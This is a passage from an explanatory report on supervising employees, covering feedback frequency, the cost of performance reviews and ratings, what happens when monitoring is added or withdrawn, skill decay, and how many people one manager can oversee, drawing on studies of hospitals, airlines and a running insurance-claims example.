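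Regular feedback during the year may make the final review easier to accept. Pichler and colleagues pooled 18 samples with 5,227 people and found a correlation of 0.45 between how often people received feedback and how favourably they reacted to their appraisals. These reactions included whether people thought the appraisal was fair and accurate, whether they were satisfied with it and whether it made them want to improve. Knowing the standards in advance had a similar correlation with reactions, at 0.49 across 19 samples. The link with feedback frequency was stronger where people knew the standards and where they received good ratings, though these two findings rest on only eight and eleven samples respectively.

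These correlations probably overstate the effect of frequency itself. One of the measures that Pichler and colleagues counted as feedback frequency covered the rater's ability to give "clear, timely, frequent, and constructive feedback". If a supervisor scores well on that, his staff may accept his reviews because he is clear and helpful rather than because he gives feedback often. People who like their supervisor may also remember more conversations with him than people who don't.

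Workers may like a review without working better after it. Multiasistencia's repairers did no better with weekly reports than with monthly ones, whatever they thought of them. Still, a handler who hears about her excess errors in April and July won't be shocked to find them in her December review, and she will have had time to fix them.

### What reviews cost

The Corporate Leadership Council's estimate of 210 hours a year for each manager and 40 for each employee gives a total of 610 hours for the claims supervisor and his ten handlers, or 61 hours per handler. Pulakos also puts the annual cost for an organisation of 10,000 people with average salaries at more than $35 million, or over $3,500 per person, including staff time in human resources, training and software. Pulakos worked for CEB, the advisory firm behind the Council, so these are a company's own estimates and are better as a rough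 guide than as a measurement.

The 210 hours include goal setting, mid-year and year-end reviews, rating and calibration. A company that dropped ratings but kept everything else would save only part of that time.

Cincinnati spent about $7,500 on each teacher it evaluated, more than 90% of it on the evaluators' salaries. Spread over five years, that is $1,500 a year, less than half of CEB's figure for an ordinary employee. The comparison is rough, because Cincinnati's figure leaves out the teachers' own time, the ordinary annual evaluations and the lessons that the evaluators would otherwise have taught. Taylor and Tyler estimate that a pupil who has a weak teacher instead of a strong one loses about 0.19 standard deviations in maths. But only an evaluator's own pupils miss her lessons, while her visits help the pupils of several teachers, year after year. A thorough evaluation every few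 years still looks like better value than an elaborate annual review, at least for experienced people who seldom get detailed feedback.

### Should employers stop giving ratings?

By 2016 several large companies had decided that annual ratings weren't worth the effort. Eli Lilly, Adobe and Gap dropped them, and Accenture, Deloitte and Microsoft abandoned or cut back their appraisals. In the debate that Pulakos moderated, Colquitt of Eli Lilly, Ollander-Krane of Gap and the psychologist Kevin Murphy argued for abolishing ratings.

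Some critics have called performance rating a failed experiment. Researchers had spent decades rewriting the scales and training the raters, with little improvement. In the critics' view, most managers can rate accurately but have no reason to. Suppose a claims supervisor gives a handler a 4 when her work deserves a 2. She gets a bigger rise, he avoids an argument and his team looks good. If he gives her the 2, she is unhappy and he usually gets no reward for being honest. The critics also argued that employees want ratings less than they claim to. In a study by Barankay, 75% of people said they wanted to know their rank, but most chose a job without rankings when given the choice.

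Adler, Campion and Grubb replied that employers will judge people whether or not they call it a rating. Many of the companies that announced the end of ratings still had managers recommend a pay rise or bonus as a percentage, which is effectively a rating. Deloitte adopted a short scale on which managers say, for instance, whether they would always want the employee on their team. Adler, Campion and Grubb also doubted that managers would talk to their staff more if they had fewer forms to fill in. They cited a Korn Ferry study in which developing people ranked last among 67 management skills, and saw no reason to expect managers to get better at it with less paperwork.

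The critics' point about motives counts against their own proposal. A supervisor who inflates ratings to keep the peace has the same reason to write flattering comments or recommend a generous bonus. Inflation would also be harder to spot without ratings, since a company can compare 40 ratings quickly but has to read 40 written reports.

Paying according to performance helps keep strong performers only if the extra money goes to the right people. This is a problem for the defenders too, who argue for such pay by citing research in which strong performers were more likely to leave when their pay grew slowly. With ratings as noisy as these, some of the insurer's three large rises will probably go to the wrong handlers, and the best ones may leave anyway. The insurer could reduce the damage by basing small pay differences on one year's rating and large ones on several years' ratings, preferably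 from more than one supervisor.

At the time, the companies that dropped ratings had produced little evidence about whether doing so helped. Adler, Campion and Grubb called the idea that dropping ratings motivates employees an untested hypothesis, and many of the supposed tests would have compared one kind of rating with another. Pulakos adds that more than 25 years of research had found no discernible effect on performance from changing the formal system. The Cincinnati result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the district sent skilled people to watch the work, which is a much bigger change than a new form.

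Some employers must keep ratings because laws or regulations require them, as in much of the civil service. They can still separate decisions about rewards from feedback meant to help people improve, as Meyer, Kay and French suggested in 1965. The claims supervisor could send in a rating of the handler each December for the pay decision, and an experienced handler from another office could spend a few days every couple of years going through her files with her, with no effect on her pay.

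## What happens to performance when supervision is tightened or withdrawn?

When checks stop, people may do worse because they put in less effort or lose skill. Suppose the claims supervisor takes six months' leave, nobody replaces him, and the handler's payment errors rise. She may have stopped rereading her letters because nobody else will look at them, or she may have forgotten how to settle a kind of claim that she has seen only once since he left. His return will probably fix the problem if it is effort, but he will have to teach her again if she has lost skill.

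A manager can usually tell whether a worker's performance fell because of reduced effort or lost skill. Effort can drop within days, while skill fades over weeks or months, mostly in tasks that people rarely do. The manager can also watch the work, because a worker who gets everything right while being watched still has the skill.

### When effort drops

Economists often assume that employees are "rational cheaters", who slack whenever they expect to gain more than they risk. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested this at a company whose employees phoned people to ask for donations. The callers earned more when they recorded more pledges, so they had a reason to record pledges that nobody had made. To catch them, the company phoned back some of the supposed donors. The researchers varied how much of this checking the callers could notice, while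 the company kept phoning enough donors to measure the cheating.

Many of the callers cheated more when the company seemed to be checking less, but many others didn't react at all. Those who cheated more tended to think the company treated its employees unfairly. That doesn't prove that fair treatment prevents cheating, since a caller who cheats may find it convenient to think badly of the company.

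If a manager stops checking ten people, several are likely to carry on as before while a few get much worse, rather than all ten getting slightly worse. A small drop in the team's average could hide the large declines.

Hospital hand washing is a good place to study effort, because everyone on a ward knows how to do it and a decline during a shift can't be due to lost skill. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* describes research on more than 4,000 caregivers. At the start of a 12-hour shift, they washed their hands on 43% of the occasions when they should have, and at the end they did so on 35%.

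In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, the same researchers (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) followed 71 units in 42 hospitals that gave caregivers electronic badges. The system recorded when a caregiver entered a patient's room and whether she used the soap or sanitiser dispenser, and managers could see each person's record. The units introduced the badges at different times over three years, so the researchers could separate the effect of monitoring from general trends.

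Dispenser use rose from 28.4 to 46 times a day per bed, according to UCLA Anderson Review, while workers without badges showed no change. RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016), which includes an interview with Staats, reports that compliance rose from about 40% to 55% of occasions. Not every unit improved. Staats and colleagues found that units with higher compliance beforehand gained more, even though they had less room to improve. Monitoring seems to have worked best where staff already took hand washing seriously.

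Use of the dispensers rose for 20 months and then began to fall. After three years it had returned to its level in the first month of monitoring, which was still well above the level before the badges. The researchers calculated that the whole gain would take ten years to disappear at that rate. This extrapolates a long way from little more than a year of decline, but it suggests that monitoring loses its effect slowly while it stays in place.

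### When the hospitals stopped monitoring

Some of the units gave up the badges when their budgets ran out, typically after about a year. Several kept counting how often people used the dispensers, and in those units hand washing fell below where it had been before the badges arrived.

It is less clear how far compliance fell below its starting level. RFID Journal puts compliance in these units at about 46% before monitoring and 44% after it ended. UCLA Anderson Review reports a much larger fall, from 35 dispenser uses a day to 28.4, but it also gives 28.4 as the starting level for the whole study, so one of those two uses of the figure may be a mistake. The number of units is also small, at nine according to Staats and colleagues' 2015 conference abstract or twelve at nine hospitals according to RFID Journal. The evidence that the gain disappeared is fairly good, but it is more doubtful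 that the badges left hand washing worse than if nobody had ever introduced them.

In Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, Dai suggests that monitoring crowded out the caregivers' own motives. A nurse who used to wash her hands to protect patients may start doing it to protect her record, and then have neither reason once monitoring ends. Dai adds that the team had no data on the psychology. The caregivers may instead have concluded that management no longer cared about hand washing. The hospitals that stopped monitoring also weren't chosen at random. One that could no longer afford badges may have been short of nurses too, and a rushed nurse is more likely to skip washing her hands.

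Whichever explanation is right, months of more frequent washing didn't create a lasting habit. The spot checks on Sen's interviewers in Uganda had a more lasting effect, probably because they taught something, while the badges only gave caregivers a reason to do what they already knew how to do. Before withdrawing checks, a manager should ask how much of the improvement came from teaching.

An experiment with hospital nurses fits this idea. *Improving hand hygiene in hospitals* compares a "nudge", which reframed the message about washing, with a "boost", which taught nurses to understand the risks. The nudge had the stronger immediate effect, but the effect of the boost held steady for a week after it ended. The researchers call this finding tentative, and it comes from only three wards and one week of follow-up.

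### Withdrawing feedback gradually

People who are still learning may do better if feedback becomes rarer in stages. In *Reduced Relative Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Motor Skill Learning*, Winstein and Schmidt (1990) had people practise a precise arm movement. Some saw their score after every attempt, while others saw it after only half of their attempts, frequently at first and rarely towards the end. Both groups improved about equally in practice, but the second group did better in later tests without scores. People who always receive a score probably come to rely on it, as they may with very specific feedback.

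The claims supervisor could similarly go through every file with a new handler in the first month, then two a day, then two a week. Handling an insurance claim is very different from moving an arm in a laboratory, so he should use her error rate to decide when to reduce the reviews.

Tapering is less promising where the problem is effort. If a nurse washes her hands only because someone keeps a record, then checking her every other day, and later every other week, will probably just delay the decline by a few months. The employer would do better to keep some checks permanently. To save money, it could make them rare and unannounced, since people who can't predict a check have reason to take care every day.

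### When skill fades

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 189 results on how well people kept a skill they didn't use, then removed outliers, which left 178. Most of the studies tested people just after training and again after a gap. The researchers measured the loss in standard deviations, which show how large a change is relative to the ordinary differences between people.

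They put the loss at about 0.1 standard deviations within the first day and 1.4 after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.4 means that about 92% of people who have just finished training would outperform the average person who finished more than a year ago. (The article's own wording is that the average participant performed at less than 92% of the earlier level, which makes the loss seem much smaller than it is.)

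The losses didn't grow smoothly with time. The researchers sorted the studies into eight ranges of time, and across these the correlation between the length of the gap and the score was only −0.51. The loss also depends a good deal on the kind of task, and different studies tested different tasks after different gaps, so a two-month gap in one study may have involved an easier task than a two-week gap in another.

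| Kind of task or measure | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Cognitive (such as problem solving and decisions) | 1.15 |
| Physical (such as strength and coordination) | 0.75 |
| Measured by accuracy | 1.00 |
| Measured by speed | 0.32 |
| Artificial (such as laboratory mazes) | 0.98 |
| Natural (such as typing or flying on instruments) | 0.93 |

Skills faded fastest on cognitive tasks and on tasks that people had to do accurately. Settling a claim is both, which is a problem for the insurer. A handler who returns after a year away may type and move through the software at nearly her old speed while making many more mistakes, so her supervisor shouldn't take a quick first week as a sign that she is ready to work alone.

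These comparisons combine all the gaps and can mislead where one kind of task overlaps with another. Arthur and colleagues expected people to forget fixed sequences, such as a pilot's checks before take-off, faster than continuous tasks, such as tracking a target. They found the opposite, but suspected this was because many more of their continuous tasks were cognitive. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another pooled analysis, found that people do forget fixed sequences faster. The second finding is more believable because of the imbalance in the first analysis, and a written checklist is an easy precaution in either case.

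The setting may also matter. People kept much more of their skill when they took the later test in the same place and the same way as the original. This difference, 1.13 standard deviations, was the largest in the analysis, but it rests on only four results from changed settings. It still makes sense to train the handler on the insurer's real software and letters.

Most of the evidence is from laboratories, and many of the gaps were short. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on a much larger set of 1,344 results from 457 reports to estimate how fast skills with a physical component fade. The loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. People who didn't use a skill had lost half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

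So a nurse who learns to set up an unfamiliar pump in January and doesn't use one again until mid-July may have lost about half the accuracy she gained in training. These figures don't directly cover purely mental tasks such as reading a policy, and skill at those may fade faster. According to the analysis, testers should also be careful not to confuse what people have kept with what they relearn during the test. If the nurse sets up the pump five times and her supervisor averages the results, the later attempts will hide how badly she did on the first, which is the only one that counts in an emergency.

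### When to refresh a skill

All these figures are for skills that people don't use. A handler who settles water damage claims every day keeps practising after her supervisor stops checking, so she is unlikely to forget how. She can still drift into a bad shortcut without noticing, but through lack of correction rather than lack of practice. Her skill with the flooded factory is at greater risk, because she might see one such claim a year. An employer can therefore reduce checks on routine work sooner than it can drop refresher training for rare and serious cases. An AI agent whose model weights stay fixed doesn't lose skill through disuse, though it may still check its own work less carefully as a task goes on.

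People rarely need to perform resuscitation, but when they do, they must do it well immediately. Certificates in basic life support commonly last two years, but without practice most people lose proficiency well before then. In *Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills*, Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to practise chest compressions and breaths on a manikin every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. At the end of the year, 58% of the monthly group performed excellent resuscitation, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% of those who practised every six months and 15% of those who practised once a year.

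Monthly practice was clearly best, and the differences between the other three groups were fairly small. But the trial can't show that a month is the right gap in itself, because people who practised monthly also practised far more in total. Twelve sessions might have worked well in any arrangement. Even with monthly practice, about four in ten people fell short of the standard.

An employer should weigh the time and money each refresher takes against the harm a mistake would do. A few minutes with a manikin every month is a small burden compared with a death. For the factory claim, the supervisor could give the handler an old file once or twice a year, let her settle it from the beginning without help, and compare her answer with what the insurer paid. This would show him what she has forgotten and give her practice.

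### When close supervision does harm

Even if effort falls when checks stop, more checking is not always safer, because people can take a check as a sign that their manager doesn't trust them. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a simple game. One player, the agent, had 120 points and decided how many to give up. The other player, the principal, received two points for each one given up. Before the agent decided, the principal could leave the choice open or require a minimum.

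In the version with a minimum of 10, agents gave about 23 points on average when the principal trusted them to choose freely and about 17.5 when the principal imposed the minimum. A minimum would always help the principal if agents were purely selfish, because they would otherwise give nothing. But many agents who would have given more than the minimum cut back once a principal imposed it.

The agents didn't hold back in the same way when the experimenters imposed the minimum, so they were reacting to the principal's decision rather than to the limit itself. This suggests that supervisors can reduce the harm by not singling anyone out. If the claims supervisor suddenly starts reading all of one handler's letters, the handler will probably take it as an accusation. She has less reason to take it personally if the insurer reads a sample of everyone's letters, including those of its best handlers.

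The effect is also smaller than the original result suggests. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times and found that agents did resent control, but usually not enough to make it a bad choice for the principal. A higher minimum also forces the least generous agents to give more. Control therefore reduces goodwill among people who would have worked well anyway, but gets more effort from those who wouldn't. It is most likely to be worthwhile where the worst performance would be very bad, as with a nurse who never washes her hands.

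Close observation can do a different kind of harm when workers know better ways of doing the job than the official one. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a huge mobile phone factory in southern China, where managers could see every line across an open floor. Bernstein placed students on the lines as ordinary workers, and they found that their colleagues had worked out faster methods and hid them whenever a manager came near. The workers thought it was easier to follow the official method in front of managers than to explain why theirs was better.

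Bernstein then put curtains around four of the factory's 32 lines. Output on the curtained lines rose by 10% to 15% and stayed higher over the following months. The workers could still see one another, and the factory still counted what each line produced, so only their methods were private. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for leaving people alone and much better evidence for checking results instead of methods, provided that the results are easy to measure and a new method that fails does little damage.

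Neither condition holds for hand washing. A hospital can't easily trace an infection to one unwashed hand, and nurses who skip the dispenser are unlikely to find a better method, so the hospital has good reason to monitor hand washing itself. Claims handling is in between. The supervisor could let the handler settle small claims in her own order and judge her by her error rate, but still require her to confirm the date of loss before making a large offer.

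### Does electronic monitoring help on average?

Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance overall. Monitoring was associated with more stress whatever form it took, though the correlation was small (0.11). Workers had better attitudes to monitoring when it was less invasive and their employers were open about it.

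This may seem hard to reconcile with the hospitals, where dispenser use rose by more than 60% in the first month. But an average across many workplaces can be close to zero because monitoring helps in some, does nothing in others and makes things worse in a few. The hospitals had several advantages. The badges measured an action that the caregivers fully controlled, that most of them agreed was right, and that they had been neglecting more than half the time. The mechanics at the gas utility could satisfy their measure by moving time between categories, whereas a nurse can hardly improve her hand-washing record except by using the dispenser. (She could press it and walk on, of course.)

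The insurer's log of closed files is more like the gas utility's data, because a handler can close more files by choosing easy ones or reading the policy carelessly.

### When workers stop expecting attention

In *Managerial Attention and Worker Performance*, Halac and Prat (2016) offer a theory of how supervision can fail without anyone deciding to end it. A manager can work to become able to notice good performance, for example by learning the job or setting aside time to read files. This ability can lapse without the worker knowing, and the manager has to do that work again to restore it. The worker values recognition, so she tries harder when she thinks her manager will notice.

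Suppose the handler begins the year 80% sure that her supervisor still reads her files closely. If he does, there is a 30% chance in any month that he will praise her for good work. If he doesn't, he never praises her. She works well for three months and hears nothing. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, she should now be 58% sure that he is paying attention. After six silent months the figure is 32%, and after a year it is 5%. Her confidence should fall this way even if he has been reading her files closely all along without praising her.

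As the worker loses confidence, she makes less effort. The manager then has less good work to notice, so he gains less from paying attention. In Halac and Prat's model, the manager responds at first by investing more, but not enough to stop the decline, and eventually invests less and less. The longer the silence lasts, the less likely the pair are to return to their earlier performance.

In the model, the decline doesn't happen if the manager looks for bad work instead. When the handler becomes careless, there are more errors to find, so the manager has more reason to look. This is a reason for managers to keep some checks for mistakes, even if they prefer to motivate people with praise.

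The theory is one possible explanation for the slow decline in the hospitals after month 20. The badges still worked, but a nurse who had heard nothing about her record for a year might well have assumed that nobody was reading it. The researchers couldn't test this because they didn't know what managers did with the records. A fairly easy test would be to have managers in some units mention each person's record to them every month and leave the other units as they were.

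## How many people can one manager keep on track?

A manager can keep more people on track when they work separately, know the job well and seldom need help, and when the manager has little work of his own. IZA World of Labor's *Can firms oversee more workers with fewer managers?* concludes from the variety of company structures that no universal rule applies, and a 2021 review by the Center for Evidence-Based Management also found no universal best number. Some early writers on management, however, put the limit at five or six.

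### Counting relationships

The best-known argument for a small span comes from V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris. He published it in 1933, and it reached more readers through *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937). Graicunas pointed out that a manager has to think about relationships as well as individuals. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he has a relationship with each of them. Dick and Harry also each have an opinion of the other, which Tom must bear in mind when they work together. And each behaves differently when the other is in the room. That makes six relationships for a manager who supervises only two people.

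A manager with n direct reports has n relationships with individual reports and n(2^(n − 1) − 1) with groups of them, if each group counts once for every member. The reports have n(n − 1) relationships with one another. The total is n(2^(n − 1) + n − 1).

| Direct reports | With one person | Between reports | With groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
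| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 5,110 | 5,210 |

Adding a fifth direct report more than doubles the total number of relationships, and adding a sixth more than doubles it again. Graicunas concluded that a manager should have at most five direct reports, and probably only four, unless the work is routine.

His arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish a limit, because it counts every relationship that could exist and most of them take up none of the manager's time. By this count, the claims supervisor, with his ten handlers, has 5,210 relationships. At one minute each per week, they would take 87 hours, but most of the possible groups of handlers never meet.

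The total also depends on how you count. Graicunas gave a second version of his table that counts each pair and each group only once. In that version, a manager with five direct reports has 41 relationships instead of 100, although the job is the same.

Graicunas turned his count of relationships into a limit by assuming that one supervisor can watch at most 12 relationships between direct reports and 28 with groups of them. Those are exactly the figures for four direct reports, so he assumed the answer he was trying to prove. His psychological evidence was that most people can repeat no more than six digits they have just heard. That has little to do with supervising people, because a manager can take notes and deal with one person at a time.

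Graicunas argued that people are harder to supervise when their work depends on one another's. He gave the example of a British general in the First World War who had six direct subordinates. Six was manageable because three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) also exempts the lowest level of supervision, where people repeat the same operation and managers control the work through individual output figures.

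Ten handlers who settle separate claims are fairly close to that exception. But if an engineer, an accountant, a lawyer and the handler all work on the flooded factory, each needs the others' conclusions, and those four might take up more of a manager's time than the ten handlers do. The manager can't work out how much more from the formula. *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas* (Nickols, 2011) goes through all the formulas and concludes that the right number is a judgement call.

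### The cost of extra layers

Giving each manager fewer people to supervise requires more managers, and usually more layers between the top of the company and the people who do the work. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that companies lose some control at every layer, and that this limits how large they can grow.

Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. Some control is lost because people garble the instructions they pass down and the information they pass up, even when everyone wants the same thing. He cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one, 18 people copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous person's copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

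Losses compound as instructions pass down through levels of management. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example in which 90% of the top manager's instructions reach the middle manager intact and 95% of those reach the worker, so the worker receives 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of what the top manager intended. If a company has n levels and the same fraction a survives each handover, a^(n − 1) of the original instructions reaches the bottom level. The same calculation applies to a chain of dependent steps.

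Suppose a company has 100 workers. If each manager has ten reports, it needs ten managers and one person above them, so instructions pass through two handovers. If each manager has five reports, it needs 20 managers, four people above them and one at the top, which makes three handovers. If each handover preserves 90% of the instructions, 81% reach the workers with ten reports per manager and 73% with five.

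A manager with five reports can spend twice as long with each, so more should survive each handover. The second company catches up if the share that survives each handover rises from 90% to a little over 93%. That rise seems small, but the company also has to pay 25 managers instead of 11.

The assumption that nobody repairs a garbled message is too pessimistic. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend it by arguing that an instruction lost at one level is unlikely to reach the next level correctly. Bartlett's volunteers could not go back to the original drawing of the owl, but a handler who receives a nonsensical instruction about excesses can ring head office, and head office can send all 100 handlers the same written rule.

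Calvo and Wellisz objected in 1978 that the result depends on how supervision works. They argued that extra layers don't limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also reject this argument, and say that Camacho and White refuted it mathematically. Even if they are right, Williamson's model is more useful as a reminder that narrow spans have a drawback than as a way to calculate the best span.

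The cost of narrow spans also depends on where in the company they are. In the example with spans of five, 20 of the 25 managers are at the bottom level, so widening spans there saves the most in wages. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* weighs managers' wages against slow decisions, and finds that spans should generally widen towards the bottom. The difference between levels shrinks as delay matters more, and disappears if wages don't matter at all. General Sir Ian Hamilton, whom Graicunas quoted, had given similar advice from experience, recommending groups of about three near the top of an organisation and six near the bottom.

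### Workers who ask for help

The number of people a manager can keep on track can also depend on how often they need the manager's help. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) argues that companies have managers because nobody can know everything and it is difficult to find out who can solve a hard problem. In its model, workers learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the ones they can't solve up to someone who specialises in the exceptions.

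How many people a manager can supervise depends on how much time he has, how often each worker asks for help, and how long each request takes. Suppose each handler deals with 40 claims a week, and the supervisor has 24 hours a week for his team. An experienced handler who gets stuck on 5% of her claims asks two questions a week. If each question takes 15 minutes, she needs half an hour of his time, so he has time for 48 handlers like her. A new handler who gets stuck on 20% of her claims asks eight questions and needs two hours, so he has time for only 12 like her.

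He should plan for fewer than that, because several questions may arrive at once, and a handler who has to wait until Thursday for an answer may guess instead. The example also shows why training can widen a span. If a month of coaching halves the number of questions, the supervisor can take on twice as many people, or keep the same people and read more of their files.

People ask only about problems they recognise, so this account of supervision is incomplete. The handler who misreads the excess rule won't ask about it because she thinks she understands it, and so she seems to need no help. The supervisor therefore has to set aside time to look at work that nobody has asked him about, and he will have too little time for this if the company sets spans purely by the number of questions.

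### Supervisors at four airlines

The best-known evidence for small spans comes from airports. Before a plane leaves, people in a dozen jobs, from pilots and mechanics to caterers and cabin cleaners, must finish their work quickly, and a delay in one job can hold up the others. Gittell's *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* (2001) found that these workers coordinated better and departures went better where supervisors supervised fewer people.

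The study covered nine sites at Southwest, American, Continental and United over 12 months, according to Brandeis University's *Relational Coordination as a Framework for Performance Improvement and Positive Change*. Gittell measured quality and efficiency, adjusting both for differences in the airlines' products. "Relational coordination" meant how well the groups communicated and got on to fit their work together, including whether they shared goals and respected one another.

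Gittell had expected the opposite result. Many people at the time believed companies should remove supervisors to empower workers, and American had spent a decade doing so. Gittell's later account, *Engaging Co-workers in Relational Leadership*, compares the two extremes. American's airport supervisors had an average of 33.8 workers each, and Southwest's had 8.7.

The supervisors at American spent their limited time setting standards, measuring performance and working out which group to blame for a delay. "We only have time to focus on the bad apples," one of them said. At Southwest, supervisors asked why a flight had left late and discussed how to prevent another delay. They also loaded bags and filled in for people on breaks, so they saw the work for themselves.

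For every 100 workers, American would have needed about three supervisors and Southwest between 11 and 12. Southwest's supervisors also did some of the work that it would otherwise have paid other people to do, which reduced the difference in cost.

This is good evidence that spans of around nine can work well for closely connected jobs, but weaker evidence that a smaller span was the cause. There were only nine sites, and measuring each one monthly for a year adds little information about something that changes as slowly as a company's structure. Southwest also differed from American in other ways. Its workers dealt with most minor misconduct themselves, and one supervisor compared the company to a family. Tripling the number of supervisors at American might not have made its planes leave any sooner if the supervisors had kept assigning blame.

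Gittell's explanation also differs from Graicunas's. Graicunas thought connected work gives a manager too many relationships to control. Gittell reports that other researchers found no significant increase in how much supervisors coordinated when work was more connected. The workers did more of the coordinating themselves, and close contact with a supervisor seems to have helped them share goals and make sense of results. A supervisor with 34 reports can still give instructions but has little time to find out why the fuel truck was late.

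### How managers supervise larger teams

As teams grow, managers also supervise differently. *Management Controls in Hierarchies* (Flassak, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 948 middle managers at a large professional services firm and matched their answers with those of their employees and bosses. Team sizes came from the firm's records.

Middle managers with larger teams relied more on methods they could apply to everyone at once, such as measuring the team's results or repeating the firm's standards in speeches. They relied less on methods they had to fit to each person, such as planning and watching an individual's work. This makes sense, since a speech takes the same time for 25 people as for five, while watching 25 people work takes five times as long.

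The pattern was weaker when employees did very different jobs, because one measure is less likely to suit them all. It did not appear among senior managers, who supervise other managers. Those managers' jobs vary more than the jobs of the people they supervise.

Flassak and colleagues didn't test whether teams with larger spans did worse work, and their results are correlations from one firm. But the change in method affects which errors a manager is likely to notice. If the claims supervisor goes from ten handlers to 25 and switches from reading files to reading monthly totals, he will still find out that the team is slow, but he is much less likely to notice that one handler is applying the excess rule wrongly.

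This evidence doesn't show how much performance would change if a company gave each manager more people to supervise. Companies tend to put more people under a manager where the work is easy to supervise, so large teams may look better than they would if team sizes were set at random. A large insurer could run a much better test by choosing at random which offices get an extra supervisor and comparing payment errors a year later.

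### How large teams are now

Teams in the United States have grown on average, though most managers still have small ones. *Span of Control* (Harter, January 2026) reports figures from the polling and consulting company Gallup. The mean number of direct reports per manager was 12.1 in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50% higher than in 2013. The median stayed at about five or six. About two-thirds of managers have fewer than ten reports, but 13% have 25 or more, which pulls up the mean.

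The median describes managers better than it describes workers. Even if every manager in that 13% had exactly 25 reports, their teams would contain more than a quarter of all employees. So a handler is considerably more likely to be in a large team than her supervisor is to run one.

Almost all managers (97%) also do some work of their own, such as serving customers, and it takes up a median of 40% of their time. Managers who spent more than that were less engaged (Gallup's term for being involved in and enthusiastic about work), and the gap grew with the size of the team. The example of Southwest's supervisors suggests that the type of work matters too. A supervisor who loads bags beside his team can see how they are doing, but a claims supervisor who shuts his door to settle his own files can't.

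Gallup argues that feedback matters more than team size. Across seven studies with 44,025 responses, about 70% of employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged, whatever the size of their team, compared with about 25% of other employees. Harter recommends that managers talk with each person for 15 to 30 minutes every week.

The difference is large enough to take seriously, but it is a correlation between survey answers. People who enjoy their jobs may be more likely to call a conversation meaningful, and good managers probably do many other things that keep people engaged. Gallup also sells tools for choosing managers, measuring engagement and coaching, and the article recommends them. More frequent feedback can make work better or worse, so a weekly conversation is a sensible default that a manager can adjust.

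An earlier Gallup article reports that teams with fewer than ten members have both the highest and the lowest engagement, and suggests that managers have more influence in small teams. That may be true, but chance would produce the same pattern even if every manager were equally good, because a small team's average is based on only a few answers and so varies more.

### A manager's week

A manager can better estimate his own limit by adding up his hours. If he spends 40% of a 40-hour week on his own work, he has 24 hours left. Weekly half-hour check-ins with 12 reports would take six of those hours, which looks easy.

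Suppose he spends another 15 minutes on each person, reading files before the conversation and writing notes afterwards. Formal reviews add about four hours a week, based on the Corporate Leadership Council's estimate of 210 hours a year. The table's figures rest on the assumption that this estimate is for a team of 12 and that review time grows in proportion to team size.

| Hours per week | 12 reports | 25 reports |
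|---|---|---|
| Half-hour check-ins | 6 | 12.5 |
| Preparation and notes | 3 | 6.3 |
| Formal reviews, averaged over the year | 4 | 8.4 |
| Left from 24 hours | 11 | −3.2 |

With 12 reports, the manager has 11 hours left, or 55 minutes per person, for questions, emergencies, hiring and meetings with his own boss. With 25, he is three hours short before doing any of that work.

He could drop his own work entirely, which would free 16 hours and leave him about 13 for everything else, but someone would have to do that work. He could instead hold the check-ins every two weeks, which would halve the time for conversations and preparation. That would leave him about six hours, or 15 minutes per person per week, but an error could go unnoticed for twice as long.

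Shorter, more frequent checks have the same problem. Ten minutes a day with each of 25 handlers takes almost 21 hours a week, which leaves the manager three hours for everything else.

A manager's largest workable span is generally the hours he has for the team, minus fixed commitments such as meetings, divided by the hours each person needs. The same calculation applies to a person who supervises AI agents, with different numbers. Suppose meetings take five of the supervisor's 24 hours. An experienced handler needs about 1.6 hours a week, including half an hour for her questions, so he can manage 12 like her. A new handler who needs two hours for questions takes up 3.1 hours, so he can manage only six like her. These figures are invented and come close to Gallup's mean and median only by coincidence, but they show how one supervisor can reasonably have twice the span of another in the same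 building.

If the insurer insists on giving the supervisor 25 handlers, he will probably have to share the check-ins with a few of the most experienced ones. American Airlines tried something similar when it appointed "lead agents" from among the workers to help its supervisors. The lead agents directed operations but weren't responsible for coaching or feedback, so they did little to replace the attention workers had lost. The insurer would do better to make its senior handlers responsible for reviewing other handlers' files and give them fewer claims of their own. That would in effect add a layer of management, and the insurer should count the hours spent on those reviews before it concludes that the wider span has saved money.

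## How long should the gap between checks be?

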